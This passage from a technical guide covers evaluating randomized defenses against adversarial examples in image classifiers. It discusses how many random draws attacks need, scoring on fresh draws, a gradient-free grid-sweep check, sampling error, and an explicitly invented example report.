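The number of random draws an attack needs depends on the defense and on how much the attacker may change the input. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its randomized defense with an attack that averaged over 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. Going from 10 draws to 20 lowered robust accuracy by about 1 point when changes were limited to 1/255, and by 6.3 points when they were limited to 8/255. At the larger limit, 20 draws were therefore too few to show where accuracy stops falling.

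Many evaluations use few random draws per attack step. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 76.10% on CIFAR-10 for a randomized defense, against 100 attack steps with 5 draws each. Its other tests include attacks with fewer steps, an attack without gradients and altered photos built on a different network. But more steps can't replace more draws. In *DRIFT*, robust accuracy at the larger perturbation sizes fell by about 19 points between 5 and 20 draws. Tests with more draws may also be in an appendix, where Dashtbani and colleagues put their results for 25, 50 and 100 averaged answers. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness research, says earlier tests of diffusion-based purification assumed without checking that a single draw is enough.

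The tester should raise the number of steps and the number of draws separately, to see which one still affects the attack's success rate. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They think few realistic attackers could compute 100 steps but not 1,000.

An attack with 100 steps and 100 draws per step needs 10,000 gradients per photo. At 50 milliseconds per gradient, 1,000 photos take nearly six days on one machine. The tester can save time by running the faster attacks first and skipping the slowest one on photos where a faster attack already fools the model on nearly every draw.

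### Lucky draws

The random draws used to score an attack must be new, not ones the attack has already used. Suppose an altered photo fools the model on 10% of draws, and the attack checks it once after each of 20 steps. The chance of at least one wrong answer is 88%, so an attack that stops at the first wrong answer will usually record a success, even though the photo fails on 90% of new draws.

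This can make a defense look weaker than it is. A DiffPure-style defense had a reported robust accuracy of 46.88% against DiffAttack, an earlier attack on purifiers. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* describes rerunning that attack, saving the altered photos and scoring them separately. Robust accuracy was then 55.49% with one purification per photo and 61.57% with 50.

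A similar shortcut can make a defense look stronger. AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, has a version for randomized models. Liu and colleagues found that it accepted an altered photo after a single wrong answer, even if the photo rarely fooled the model. They changed it to run each candidate 20 times and keep the one that fooled the model most often. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell from 62.11% to 56.25%.

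Scoring an attack takes much less time than building it. For one defense in the MEFA tests, scoring a saved photo took 27 seconds, while a full evaluation took 13 minutes. Scoring the same 60 photos three times with one purification each gave 48%, 57% and 58%. With 50 purifications, the results were between 55% and 58%.

Averaging 50 purifications into one answer changes the model, because the average acts like a vote. In a larger MEFA test, averaging raised accuracy on unaltered photos from 89% to 93%. If the shipped app runs the model only once, the tester should still use many new random draws but record the share of wrong answers on each photo instead of combining the answers.

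### Repeated attempts and unseen variants

A tester who has recorded 100 answers for each altered photo can reuse them for the repeated-attempts test by splitting them into groups the size of the number of tries the real service allows. If the service allows ten tries, the tester makes ten groups of ten and counts a group as a success for the model only if all ten answers are right. If the software fixes the noise for each input, resending the same photo gives the same answer, so the tester should send ten different altered versions of the photo instead.

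For the unseen-variant test, the tester trains the target version separately and uses it only for scoring. Carlini and colleagues recommend building the attack on models as similar to the target as possible, choosing examples that those models get confidently wrong, and fooling several models at once. The tester should keep adding substitute models until the success rate levels off, as with draws, because extra substitutes helped attackers so much in the tests on Gmail's file-type model.

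### A brute-force check on deterministic versions

Lucas and colleagues propose a further check, called the subspace grid-sweep, which looks for altered photos without using gradients. It needs a deterministic model, so a randomized one must first have its noise fixed. It works as follows:

1. Pick between one and six directions in which to change a photo. Each direction is a pattern of changes across all the pixels.
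2. Divide each direction into steps, from 1,001 for a single direction down to 9 for six directions.
3. Run the model on every combination within the permitted change, and note whether any of them fools it.
4. Test the same number of random points in the same slice, since an adversarial example may lie between the grid points.
5. Run a gradient attack restricted to the slice.

If the sweep finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none, the defense has probably made them harder to find with gradients rather than removed them.

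Lucas and colleagues tried it on k-Winners-Take-All, a defense that keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network. Other researchers had already broken this defense. The table shows the share of vulnerable photos that each method found. A photo counted as vulnerable if at least one method fooled the model on it.

| Search method | Ordinary network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid-sweep | 98% | 95% |
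| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| Gradient attack, 1 start | 92% | 63% |
| Gradient attack, 10 starts | 100% | 86% |
| Gradient attack, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

The gradient attack with ten starts found every vulnerable photo on the ordinary network, but on the defended one it missed some that plain searching found. The gap was widest with six directions, where the sweep found every vulnerable photo and the gradient attack with 20 starts found 83% of them.

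The sweep covers only a tiny part of the possible changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a full grid with 9 steps for each would have about 10^2931 points. If the tester picks six directions at random, they capture on average about 4% of the length of the most damaging change. Finding nothing is therefore weak evidence of robustness, and the sweep is mainly useful for catching a faulty gradient attack.

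Computing time also limits which models the method suits. Six directions with 9 steps each give up to 531,441 points. A purifier that runs a network 100 times per answer, at ten milliseconds a run, would need about six days to test that many points for one photo. Without fixed noise, the tester would have to run every point many times. The worked example doesn't show how well the method handles such models, because k-Winners-Take-All never used random noise.

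### Whether to test with fixed noise

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness makes a defense harder to evaluate without making it much more robust. Random noise hides whether the underlying loss is smooth. It also disrupts attacks that use only the model's answers, which testers rely on to expose misleading gradients. Carlini and colleagues observed this too in 2019, when randomized models were the most common reason such attacks failed. Each kind of randomness also tends to need its own custom attack. Lucas and colleagues therefore want anyone who publishes a randomized defense to test a deterministic version too.

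The main objection to testing with known, fixed noise is that it overstates the danger to a remote target. A remote attacker doesn't know the noise, and hiding it nearly tripled robust accuracy in Liu and colleagues' experiment. They recommend measuring separately how much robustness comes from what the purifier removes and how much comes from the attacker's uncertainty.

People who hold either position can run both tests. The fixed-noise test finds faulty attacks and gives the right figure for an attacker who knows the draw, while the hidden-draw test gives the right figure for one who doesn't. Fixing the noise can also understate the danger, because the test misses what an attacker gains by resending a photo to a model that redraws its noise.

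### Sampling error

A robust accuracy figure comes from a limited set of photos, so it would differ somewhat on another set. If a model gets a share p of n photos right, the usual 95% margin is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

For 1,000 photos at 50% accuracy, this gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.25 / 1,000) = 0.031, or about 3 percentage points either way. With 10,000 photos the margin is 1 point, and with 60 it is nearly 13. Scoring each photo on more draws doesn't remove this error. The three MEFA scorings with 50 purifications gave similar results partly because they used the same 60 photos.

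To compare two models, the tester should run both on the same photos and count the photos that only one gets right. Suppose one model gets 66% of 1,000 photos right and the other gets 63%. If 180 photos fool only the second model and 150 fool only the first, the first model leads by 30 photos. The 95% margin of error on that lead is about 1.96 × √330, or 36 photos, so the lead could be due to chance.

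### A complete report with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer plans to ship a photo classifier that adds random noise to each photo, cleans it with a small denoising network and classifies the result once, which takes 40 milliseconds. The baseline is a larger network that adds no noise, was trained on adversarial examples and takes the same time. The test uses 1,000 photos, changes of up to 8 out of 255 and 100 attack steps. The tester scores each altered photo on 100 new draws of the noise, except in the known-draw test.

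| Test | Randomized model | Baseline without noise |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photos | 88% | 86% |
| Noise removed | 2% | 48% |
| Known draw | 14% | 48% |
| Hidden draw, attack averages 1 draw | 71% | 48% |
| Hidden draw, 10 draws | 61% | 48% |
| Hidden draw, 100 draws | 56% | 48% |
| Hidden draw, 200 draws | 56% | 48% |
| Hidden draw, 200 draws, ten attempts per photo | 43% | 48% |
| Unseen variant, attack built on one leaked copy | 78% | 72% |
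| Unseen variant, attack adds eight substitutes | 66% | 63% |

The baseline has no noise to remove, reveal or redraw, so its figure stays at 48% until the target's weights change.

The attack passes the basic checks. It breaks the model almost completely when the noise is removed, and it does better when the noise draw is known than when it is hidden. Doubling the number of draws from 100 to 200 does not change the result, so the tester does not need to add more.

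The randomized model scores 2% against an owner who can edit the software, far below the baseline. Against a stranger who sends one picture to a victim's phone, it scores 56% and the baseline scores 48%. This 8-point lead is larger than the margin of error for the difference, which is about 4 points even if the tester treats the two results as independent. But if the phone draws new noise each time and the stranger can send the picture ten times, the baseline leads by 5 points. The developer could keep the 56% score against resending by using a secret key to fix the noise for each input.

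Suppose the company also runs a separately trained version on its server. An attacker with the phone's weights and eight substitute models reduces the randomized model's accuracy to 66% and the baseline's to 63%, a difference too small to show which holds up better. The attacker gets only one attempt per photo in this comparison, so a server that allows retries needs a separate row in the results table.

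A tester who had stopped at one draw would have reported 71% and given the randomized model a lead of 23 points.

### Signs of a bad test

Someone judging a published result or a vendor's report should look for these problems:

- The attack uses one draw, or a small number that the tester never raised. The result is then only a loose upper limit on robust accuracy.
- The attack fails even without noise, on a network that nobody trained to be robust. Adding noise to such a test measures nothing. Approximate gradients are a common cause. In the MEFA tests, an energy-based purifier kept 49.8% robust accuracy against an attack with approximate gradients and 6.1% against one with exact gradients.
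- The report gives one headline figure for all attackers. In the invented example, anything from 2% to 71% would be a true result of some test, and only the attacker's access decides which one applies.
- There is no deterministic baseline with the same computing cost. A model that votes over 100 noisy copies uses 100 times the computation of a single run, and some of its robustness may come from the vote. The fairest first comparison is the same vote with fixed noise, followed by a larger network without noise that takes as long to run.
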